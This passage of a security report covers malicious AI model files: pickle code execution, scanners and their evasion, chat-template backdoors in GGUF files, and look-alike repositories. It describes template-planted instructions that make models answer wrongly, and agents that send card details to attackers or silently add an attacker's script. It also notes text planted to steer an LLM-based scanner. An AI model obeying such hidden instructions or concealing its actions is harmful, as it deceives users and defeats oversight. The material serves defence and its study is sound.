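The same repository may contain Python code and an older pickle copy of the weights that the publisher kept for compatibility. An organisation that wants the benefit of safetensors should therefore not download the pickle files, and should set its loading software to refuse them. Safetensors also does not protect against harmful instructions in a chat template.

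Several other formats fall between safetensors and pickle in risk. GGUF has no known dangerous operations, according to Kellas and colleagues. TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX have operations that attackers could abuse in some circumstances, although nobody had observed a real attack. TorchScript and HDF5 files can run code when loaded, so a ban on pickle alone would let them through.

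Refusing repository code is almost as simple, because the organisation only has to leave trust_remote_code off and choose models whose designs its libraries already support. It gives up some newer or more unusual models, and it still depends on the library to apply the setting correctly, which diffusers did not do before version 0.38.0. When a model is worth an exception, a programmer should read the Python files, pin the exact version and repeat the review before any update.

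Many pickle models can still load when the loader restricts which functions they can use. Python looks up every function named in a pickle through a single routine, and the Python documentation shows how to replace that routine with one that allows only listed names. The documentation's example allows five harmless built-in types and blocks the function that runs system commands. PyTorch's weights-only loading, the default since PyTorch 2.6, applies the same idea with a list suited to ordinary PyTorch models.

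Kellas and colleagues tested the list against 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function not on the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. PyTorch lets users add functions to the list, but they must judge for themselves which ones are safe.

Library developers have sometimes turned off PyTorch's default protection. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, did so because their models would not load otherwise. One of those models, which picks out names of people and places in English text, had more than a million downloads. Its users may wrongly believe that PyTorch's default still protects them.

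Weights-only loading has also had flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* describes CVE-2025-32434 (severity 9.3), which let an attacker bypass the restriction and run code. A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747 (severity 8.8), became public in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that a specially made file could corrupt the computer's memory during weights-only loading and might run code as a result. A list of permitted functions offers little protection against this kind of error, because the fault is in the program that reads the file.

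PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the second flaw. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made three days after publication, listed no exploitation (GCVE, 2026). However, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of that Linux system, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. A company that installs PyTorch from its operating system's standard packages should check the version number before relying on weights-only loading.

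If a model exists only as a pickle, an organisation can convert it to safetensors once and never let its servers open the original. Converting the pickle requires loading it, which can run any harmful instructions it contains. The conversion therefore belongs in a sandbox, meaning a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords, keys or access to other files. Staff load the model there, preferably with weights-only loading as a second barrier, save the weights as safetensors, copy out the new file and erase the machine.

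Converting a pickle to safetensors in a sandbox works best for a model that consists only of weights and has a standard design. Safetensors cannot store the other Python objects that some pickles contain, so a programmer may have to rebuild those parts from the library's code. Staff must check the publisher's signature before converting the file, because conversion changes its hash, as pruning and fine-tuning do. The sandbox could also have a flaw that lets the attacker's code escape.

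### A separate list for each library

PyTorch uses the same list of allowed functions for every model, which is why it rejects so many harmless ones. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. A model made with flair, for example, has to work with flair's published code, so PickleBall uses that code to work out which functions a flair model should need. It doesn't need the model's training program, which is rarely published.

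The user tells PickleBall which library and model type to expect. PickleBall reads the library's source code without running it. Starting from the definition of that type, it finds the kinds of object the model contains, then the kinds inside those, and so on until it finds no new ones. It then produces a policy with two lists, one of functions and classes that a pickle may import and a much shorter one of those it may call.

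PickleBall then replaces Python's ordinary pickle machine and enforces the policy while the model loads. If the file tries to call a function that is not on the second list, loading stops with an error. If it tries to import something that is not on the first list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and continues loading. An error occurs only if the program later uses the placeholder. Many models contain leftover training details that are not needed to use them, and the placeholders allowed 12 flair models to load that a stricter tool would have rejected.

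The team tested PickleBall on 336 models, 252 benign and 84 malicious. The benign models came from Hugging Face and together used 16 libraries. Two earlier research projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face with their scanners, and the team made the other two, which could get past scanners. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

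PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 (79.8%) of the benign ones. PyTorch's weights-only loading also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 (62.3%) of the benign models. Two scanners tested on the same files each missed some of the malicious models. The share of benign models loaded varied widely between libraries.

| Library | Benign models tested | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
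|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (images) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

For 11 of the libraries, PickleBall made no difference to which models would load. Its advantage came from flair, PyAnnote and YOLO, where the alternative is to load the model without restrictions. YOLO also accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Many of these models use a shortened name for code that the policy lists under a different name. This mismatch looks easier to fix than a weakness in the method would be.

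The perfect score against malicious models should be treated with more caution. Nearly all of those models came from earlier scanning projects, so the sample probably contains too few of the attacks that scanners miss. The models also used obviously dangerous functions that no legitimate model needs. Nobody had written an attack specifically to work within PickleBall's lists, which are broad. The sentence_transformers models imported five functions and classes and called two, but their policy permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to cause harm. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out.

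PickleBall is fast enough for practical use. It took a median of 14 seconds to write a policy, which needs regenerating only when the library changes, and it added less than half a millisecond to a typical load. Setting it up takes more effort, because the team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing between about 10 and 100 lines in each, before PickleBall could analyse them properly. The user also has to trust the library, because PickleBall would treat any harmful function that an attacker had built into the library's model code as part of normal loading.

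## How model scanners work and what they miss

Safe formats and restricted loaders limit what a model file can do while it loads. A model scanner examines the file beforehand, so an organisation can decide whether to load it. Pickle is the main reason to have a scanner, and publishers still use it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The share is much lower than in the survey by Kellas and colleagues, which covered popular repositories of any age.

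### From file to report

A scanner takes a file, a folder or the address of a hub repository. It identifies each file's format, unpacks any archives and searches the contents for anything that could run code. In a pickle, that mainly means the functions the file imports and the instructions that call them. Most scanners never run the file, which makes them fast and fairly safe to use. ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI, reads the file's bytes as if they were text and looks for known signs of unsafe code.

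The scanner then lists its findings, which ModelScan ranks from low to critical. Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit*, which announces another free scanner, ModelAudit, shows a sample report. It names the file, the pickle instruction that caused the alarm (REDUCE) and the function that the instruction would call, which runs operating-system commands. It also has a critical warning about CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loading. That warning is useful, but it concerns the user's version of PyTorch, and a hurried reader could mistake it for evidence against the model. ModelAudit can also produce reports that other programs can read, so a download script can block a file automatically.

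Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan. The hub displays the functions each pickle imports, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues found, 8,859 had a scan result: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 685 pickle files, about 7% of the total, had no valid result, which does not mean they passed.

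Publishers notice the false alarms too. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, one asks how to contest an "unsafe" label on its model. Someone replied by quoting Hugging Face's disclaimer, which says that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking what they download.

### Five ways to recognise a malicious file

Scanners differ mainly in how they tell an attack from the ordinary work of rebuilding a model.

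| Design | How it works | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden functions | Flags functions known to be dangerous | Known attacks in files it can read | A dangerous function missing from the list |
| List of permitted functions | Flags every function not on the list | Unfamiliar functions, even if nobody has abused them before | Harm done by combining permitted functions |
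| Data-flow analysis | Follows data through the code, from where it is obtained to where it ends up | Suspicious combinations, such as reading passwords and then sending data out | Well-disguised code, or routes that its rules leave out |
| Simulated loading | Works through the loading instructions without carrying out the risky ones | How the file would use each function | The results of calls that it does not run |
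| Real loading in a sandbox | Loads the file on an isolated machine and records what happens | Harmful actions, however well disguised | Anything that does not happen during the test |

A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python and its libraries offer many ways to run a command. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built 15 malicious pickles that each used a different function. ModelScan, which relies on a list of forbidden functions, caught 7, and PickleScan, which also uses a list of permitted ones, caught 11. Adding functions to the forbidden list would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless models that use those functions.

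A scanner that permits only listed functions can flag harmless models, and its accuracy depends on what the list includes. Three tests of Fickling, a free scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, produced very different results. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a list based on 3,000 pickle files from leading Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of harmless models, because its default list permits only a few of Python's built-in functions. Ali and Case found that it detected only two of 84 malicious models, partly because it could not read PyTorch's archives. Organisations should therefore test a scanner on the kinds of files they use, with the settings they intend to run.

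### MalHug's search of Hugging Face

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known use of data-flow analysis on models, a scanner called MalHug. Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, ran MalHug for more than three months on its own copy of Hugging Face. The scanner translates a suspicious pickle into readable Python, extracts any code that the pickle would run, and traces how data moves through that code. For example, it might flag code that reads the user's login name and then contacts an outside server, even though each step is common on its own. MalHug also uses separate rules to look for known patterns, such as malicious system commands.

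MalHug covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, some of which stole passwords from Chrome or gave an outsider control of the machine. Some of the 91 models were harmless experiments by researchers.

The search also showed why function names alone are poor evidence that a model is malicious. An initial filter for risky functions and features produced 4,639 hits, of which 91.2% were for getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use among those getattr hits. They had no independent list of the malicious models on the hub, so the number MalHug missed is unknown.

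### Loading the file for real

A sandbox test runs a model's code and observes what it does rather than predicting it, but harmless models also open files and start processes when they load. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) loaded 12,973 models and recorded their calls to the operating system. Two of its authors then reviewed the models flagged for actions such as opening network connections or starting programs. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the flagged models were false alarms.

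Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, links each recorded action to the step that caused it, so it can ignore the normal activity of Python and PyTorch. It raises an alarm only when the actions are harmful in combination, such as reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Reading the key alone does not trigger an alarm. ModelShield also runs the model on a made-up input, because some malicious code runs only when someone uses the model.

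On the 336 models from the PickleBall test, ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84 models labelled malicious. The 37 misses had several causes:

- 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these just printed a message.
- Nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked.
- Four had faulty code or missing files.
- One contained no attack and had the wrong label, as Qin and colleagues also found.

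Whether the 23 count as failures depends on whether an organisation wants to know about code that did no damage. A cautious one would, because somebody had put code where a model needs none. The nine are more worrying because they might have worked on a victim's computer. Installing the missing packages let ModelShield catch five of them. Malicious code that waits for a particular date or input could also go undetected. The sandbox test is also slower, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with less than 2.5 seconds for each of the four scanners that only read files.

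### Simulating the load with DITTO

DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, works out what a pickle would do without letting it do anything dangerous. It gives the file to the library that would normally load it, such as PyTorch. The library unpacks the file and finds the pickle, and DITTO takes over just before Python would run it. Other scanners use their own unpacking code, which can miss a pickle that the real library would load.

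DITTO then goes through the pickle's instructions in order and carries out routine ones, such as adding a number to a list. If an instruction would import, call or alter something that is not on PyTorch's weights-only list, DITTO instead creates a placeholder that records what the instruction would have done and with which inputs. DITTO also records any later use of the placeholder.

The simulated load produces a trace, a step-by-step record with an average of 2,995 entries. Most of these have nothing to do with security, so DITTO starts from the risky operations and works backwards, keeping only the entries that led to them. This leaves an average of 404 entries and cuts the amount of text by 89%.

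A language model, by default the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reads the shortened trace. Its instructions describe a harmless file as one that calls functions only to load the structure and weights of the model being scanned. The language model must explain how the file uses each risky function and then classify the file as "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

For one malicious file from Hugging Face, DITTO reduced a trace of 258 entries to two. The remaining entries showed that the file imported eval, which runs text as Python code, and called it on text the attacker supplied. The image-recognition model YOLO11 imports getattr only to fetch part of its own detection module, but ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged it as unsafe. DITTO correctly passed it.

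Qin and colleagues tested the four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle-based models. The benign models included the 685 without a valid Hugging Face result and the 21 that the hub had wrongly labelled "unsafe". Most of the other models, benign and malicious, came from the PickleBall test. The team also made nine malicious files, seven with packaging that scanners had trouble reading and two that hid which function they would call. DITTO's figures are averages of three runs because a language model's answers can vary. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and missed attacks and false alarms both lower it.

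| Scanner | Files it could analyse | False alarms among benign files analysed | Misses among malicious files analysed | F1 score | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 seconds |

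The miss rates exclude files that a scanner could not analyse, which makes the three older scanners look more accurate than they are. None of the three could analyse the seven specially packaged attacks. ModelScan marked seven malicious models as safe and, judging by its published rates, failed to analyse about nine more, so it detected roughly 76 of the 92.

DITTO produced 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven of the false alarms, the language model's verdict contradicted its own explanation, and in the other 13 the trace did not contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. The results also depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, mostly simple demonstrations that did something like print a message, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An organisation that changes the language model should therefore test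 the scanner again.

The language model also gives attackers a new target, because they can put text in a file telling it to ignore the danger. DITTO still recognised the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, but a determined attacker would try many versions. DITTO also detected all 92 attacks in the test, but that result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, even on similar attacks.

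### Malicious files that passed the hub's scan

On 20 January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scan had not marked as unsafe, a case it named nullifAI. Loading either model could connect the user's machine to an outside address and let someone there control it. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to catch similar files. The *nullifAI* entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks describes the same response but dates the discovery to February.

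ReversingLabs, which sells a scanner that detected the models, thought they looked more like a trial of the method than a serious campaign because they did not imitate a popular model. The case shows that a hub's scan can pass a working attack, but not how often this happens. PickleScan had failed to analyse the files properly, and users saw no "unsafe" label. An organisation that scans its own downloads should therefore block any file its scanner cannot fully read.

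Fixing one gap did not stop other attacks from getting past scanners. *ShadowPickle* (July 2026) reports that new attacks evaded ten scanners and the checks of four model hubs, and that one attack had a 63% evasion rate across scanners. According to Ali and Case, a model that gave an outsider control of the user's machine stayed on Hugging Face for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield flagged it.

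### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, checked the flagged ones by hand, and confirmed that eight were malicious. All four scanners might have missed others.

If DITTO flags 0.7% of the 9,992 harmless models, it will raise about 70 false alarms alongside eight true ones. The table repeats the calculation with the rates Qin and colleagues measured for two other scanners, assuming each can read every file.

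| Scanner | False alarms expected | True alarms expected | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 70 | 8 | 10% |
| ModelScan | 490 | 7 | 1.4% |
| PickleScan | 2,868 | 8 | 0.3% |

Ali and Case's actual results were similar. Their four scanners together flagged 565 models, of which only 8 (1.4%) were malicious.

The expected numbers depend heavily on which test supplied the rates. On the 252 benign models from the PickleBall test, Ali and Case counted 16 false alarms from PickleScan, while the figures from Qin and colleagues imply more than 90. The two teams may have used different versions of PickleScan or counted different warnings as alarms. At Ali and Case's rate, PickleScan would raise about 634 false alarms in the example instead of 2,868. Qin and colleagues tested only pickle-based models, so a collection of mostly safetensors files should cause far fewer alarms.

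The share of models that are malicious is also uncertain. MalHug found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about 1.3 per 10,000. At that rate, DITTO's 70 false alarms would come with only one true alarm.

Most organisations will scan far fewer than 10,000 models. One that scans 50 pickle-based models a year could expect about one false alarm every three years from DITTO, but about 14 a year from PickleScan at the higher rate. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and after a dozen false ones that person may start approving flagged models without checking them. Hugging Face also displays results from a scanner made by the company JFrog. Hugging Face's page *Third-party scanner* says that JFrog designed it to reduce false alarms, because code inside a weights file is not always malicious.

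### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan lowers the risk from ordinary attacks. In the example, ModelScan would pass about 9,500 harmless models and miss fewer than one of the eight malicious ones. A clean result would therefore reduce the chance that a model is malicious from 8 in 10,000 to about 0.7 in 10,000.

That calculation holds only if attackers have not prepared for the scanner. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling are free, so an attacker can test a file against them before uploading it, and Ali and Case assume that attackers will. If an attacker keeps changing a file until it passes, a clean result from the same scanner is almost no evidence that the file is safe. Using scanners with different designs makes evasion harder. Ali and Case recommend combining a scanner that reads the file with a sandbox test, because the scanner can find code that never runs and the sandbox can reveal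 what disguised code does.

A clean result applies only to the exact file scanned and the rules the scanner had at the time. An organisation should record the file's hash with the result and rescan its stored models when the rules change. It also needs to know which files the scanner covered. PickleScan and DITTO examine pickles, so neither checks the chat template or the Python files in the same package.

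None of these scanners can show that a model behaves well. A search for malicious code will not find a backdoor in the weights, and the made-up input in a sandbox test will almost certainly not contain the trigger that activates it. Finding a backdoor requires other tools that examine the weights or the model's answers.

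## Malicious content in chat templates and unused parts of a model file

The second threat class is hidden content, which does nothing while the model loads. It can be an instruction in the chat template that takes effect when someone uses the model, or malware in a part of the file that the loading software ignores.

The best-documented cases involve GGUF files. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that about 90% of the compressed models on Hugging Face use GGUF. Developers usually leave compression to volunteers, so anyone who wants a compressed model often has to trust a stranger's file, including its chat template.

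### How a GGUF file is laid out

A tensor is an array of numbers, and a model stores its weights in many of them. professor-moody's *GGUF Format* describes five parts of a GGUF file, in this order:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | A marker that identifies the format, its version, and the number of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named settings, including the network's design, the tokenizer and the chat template |
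| Tensor table | The name, shape, number format and position of each tensor |
| Padding | Zeros that fill the space up to the next permitted starting position |
| Tensor data | The weights |

The loader uses the tensor table to find each array and ignores bytes the table does not cover. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that an attacker can therefore add a whole program after the last tensor. The model loads and answers as before, and the loader gives no warning.

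### How a template adds instructions the user never sees

A language model receives its input as one continuous text, so it needs markers, added by the chat template, to separate the user's words from everything else. When a hospital's staff ask a model to summarise a letter, the template might write a marker for the hospital's standing instructions, the instructions themselves, a marker for the user's turn, the letter, and a marker where the answer should begin. Each model family has its own markers and works badly with the wrong ones, so an operator cannot leave the template out.

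Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a language for assembling text. They need conditions and loops for ordinary jobs, such as listing an agent's tools only when it has some. An attacker can use the same features to insert a harmful instruction into the prompt whenever the user's message contains a chosen trigger phrase. The added code takes fewer than ten lines, in a template that may have hundreds.

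The chat window shows what the user typed and what the model answered, but not the text the template assembled. The added instruction is among the standing instructions, ahead of the hospital's own, and developers train models to prioritize that part of the text. A filter on the user's message misses the instruction because it is not in the message. Checking the weights does not help either, since they are the publisher's originals. Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary tests miss it, as they miss a backdoor in the weights.

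An older flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let a template run Python code on the user's machine. According to JFrog, it affected only the llama-cpp-python library, in versions before 0.2.72. Updating the library fixes the flaw but cannot stop a template from adding text, because templates are designed to do that.

### How well the attack works

Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and with an altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the template from that of the phrase.

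One test used 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average, but the two together cut it to 14.8%. The wrong answers sounded natural. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

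The effect varied widely. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B. Among the four Llama models, the larger ones lost more accuracy, which fits the team's view that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones. The team did not show that being better at following instructions causes a model to follow hidden ones.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. No model did so without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the models included a visible address about 90% of the time, an address hidden in the answer's formatting code 81% of the time, and an encoded address about two-thirds of the time.

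The choice of serving software made little difference. The team repeated the factual test on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four common programs for running models. Accuracy with the trigger present was between 2% and 10% in all twelve combinations, because each program runs the template before running the model.

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on what it reads. Fogel and colleagues therefore used two standard tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, which measure how often an attacker can divert an agent from its task.

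| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction, so its low scores are not a sign of safety. In about 46% of its AgentDojo failures, it lost track of the instruction while reasoning about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of space before acting.

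One defence, which gives the agent extra instructions, cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. The paper's summary therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that the attack bypassed every defence in the two tests. But with this defence the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, so the defence was unusable in practice.

The team also attacked two real agent programs in a closed test environment. A shopping agent sent made-up card details to the test attacker in all four triggered trials. When the user asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready", it added the attacker's script and did not mention the script in its explanation. These trials show that the attack works outside benchmarks, but there were too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

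The team uploaded a model with an altered template to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning. Hugging Face had concluded in June 2025 that the problem was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

### Searches for malicious templates

Before November 2026, there was little evidence that anyone had used the method in an attack. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the software company Splunk, covered the roughly 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found no malicious template. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had about 50 templates to inspect. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates three months later, so his filtering may have removed some worth inspecting. His program also read only about the first 20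 megabytes of each file, enough to find the template but not malware at the end.

*Canary*, an undated web page, claims 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, with no false positives. Its definition of "malicious" is broad and includes templates that suppress content or react to what the user typed. The figure deserves little weight because the page names no authors.

### The campaigns of November 2026

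Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. He reported five malicious GGUF models, uploaded by two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. That is about one malicious model per 650,000 repositories, or one per 36,000 repositories that contain GGUF files, based on Fogel and colleagues' count of those repositories.

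An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models and advertised them as uncensored. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, a summary of an article from the Japanese outlet GIGAZINE, dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November. Both files already contained a Windows trojan after the last tensor, but nothing to start it. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

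The user had to run the command for the malware to run. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, states that chatting with the model did not infect anyone. HeadTopics says that the malware ran once an application had loaded the new template, but Düzgün's account contradicts this.

An account called timdedid uploaded the other three models, which targeted coding agents. When a trigger phrase appeared, their templates added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands could have followed it without any action by the user, which makes this campaign the more worrying one for organisations. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

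The title of Düzgün's article refers to "victims", but Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a download doesn't necessarily mean an infection. The total also dates from a day after Mir2k changed its templates, so many of those downloads probably contained a trojan that the model never offered to start.

All the details come from Düzgün's website. The reports by iXBT, GIGAZINE and the Hong Kong outlet HK01 repeat his findings, and none of them quotes Hugging Face or describes a second team's analysis of the malware. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, HK01) adds that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, but names Düzgün's site as its source. It also describes Mir2k's first uploads as clean, which contradicts Düzgün's account. Düzgün published detection rules and technical details that others can check. For now, his report is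 detailed and plausible but lacks independent confirmation.

### Malware inside the weights

An attacker can also store malware in the weights themselves. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) replaced most of the bits in selected weights with pieces of real malware, while keeping each weight's value within its usual range. They fitted 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image-recognition model. After some retraining, the model's accuracy was less than one percentage point below the original. None of the 58 antivirus engines that scanned a sample of the altered models detected the malware, because it was no longer in one recognisable piece.

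Small models had less room for malware. MobileNet, a 13.55-megabyte model, fell from 71.9% accuracy to 0.1% with 7.1 megabytes of malware inside, while a 548-megabyte model held 12.8 megabytes with no loss of accuracy. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that the least significant bits of ordinary weights can hold a lot of data, because models do not need such precise numbers. Compressed models store each weight in fewer bits, so they have less room for hidden data, but a language model's billions of weights may make up for it.

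Because such malware cannot start itself, Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim's machine already had a separate program, the receiver, which collects the pieces in the right order, checks that the malware is complete and starts it. An attacker who can install a receiver can already run programs on that machine, so the model is mainly a way to bring in more malware unnoticed. *MalModel* (2024) describes later work that used the model's own outputs as the signal to start the malware, but calls that signal unreliable. In the Mir2k campaign, the command in the model's answers took the place of the receiver, so the attackers needed the template as well as the hidden program.

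### Finding and removing hidden content

Each kind of hidden content needs its own check, and safetensors prevents only one of them.

| Hidden content | Does safetensors prevent it? | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the chat template | No | Compare the template with the publisher's original | Use the publisher's template |
| Malware after the last tensor | Yes | Compare the file's length with its declared contents | Rebuild the file from its declared contents |
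| Malware inside the weights | No | Compare the weights with the publisher's original | Use the publisher's weights |

The safetensors loader rejects a file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly, which leaves no room for an extra program at the end. But a package with safetensors weights keeps its chat template in a separate text file, which an attacker can alter just as easily. *BadTemplate* (2026) carried out the attack through the template that comes with the tokenizer, and Hugging Face's checks missed that too.

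Checking a GGUF file for extra data takes simple arithmetic. Suppose the tensor data starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,994,000,000 bytes later, at byte 5,000,000,000. If the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long, about 11.5 megabytes follow the last tensor. A few zeros may be padding, but an organisation should reject a file with anything more. Checking the length works better than searching for known malware, because one of Mir2k's files held the trojan in compressed form, without the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

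Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, performs this check and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. It also covers two other hiding places he demonstrated in the lab. As with any conversion, staff should check the file's signature before rebuilding it. Any malware hidden in the weights will remain in the rebuilt file. If no original exists to replace those weights, the remaining option is to fine-tune or compress the model, as the eight agencies suggest.

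To check a template, staff need to extract it from the file they downloaded. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. The tool needs a trustworthy original to compare against, and someone who understands templates has to read the differences because many are harmless. Hodgkinson found that volunteers often adjust templates to suit particular software, and some organisations add safety rules.

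Automatic checks can help but have gaps. A search for templates that react to a particular phrase could find timdedid's instructions but not Mir2k's, which applied to every conversation. Running the embedded template and the publisher's original on sample conversations and comparing the results would expose Mir2k's change but miss a trigger absent from the samples. An operator can avoid much of this work by ignoring the embedded template. The llama.cpp server, for example, accepts a template from a separate file, so staff can supply the publisher's original.

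A malicious template may still get past other controls, so an agent should need a person's approval before it runs commands, and staff should not run commands they did not ask the model for.

The Mir2k campaign also shows why an organisation should pin the exact version it has inspected. Anyone who had pinned the first model on 14 November would not have received the new template twelve days later. But their copy would still have contained the trojan, so pinning is useful only if the organisation has first inspected the whole file.

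## Substituted models and the checks on where a model came from

The accounts behind the November campaigns, Mir2k and timdedid, uploaded malicious models under their own names. An attacker can reach more careful users by passing off a model as the work of a publisher those users trust. This is the third threat class, the substituted model, and the harmful part could be a script, a chat template or the weights. A provenance check can reject such a model without anyone having to find the harmful part.

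### How the wrong model arrives

The simplest method is a look-alike name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code at a different address, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to a genuine OpenAI document. The one real difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the script that did this was named as if it checked the files' integrity.

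The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. Because download counts can be inflated, a high count is a poor reason to trust a repository.

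An attacker can also take over a real account name that its owner has given up. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. In 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a new model at the old address. Programs that request the original model stop working when the account is deleted, so users have some warning before an attacker registers the name.

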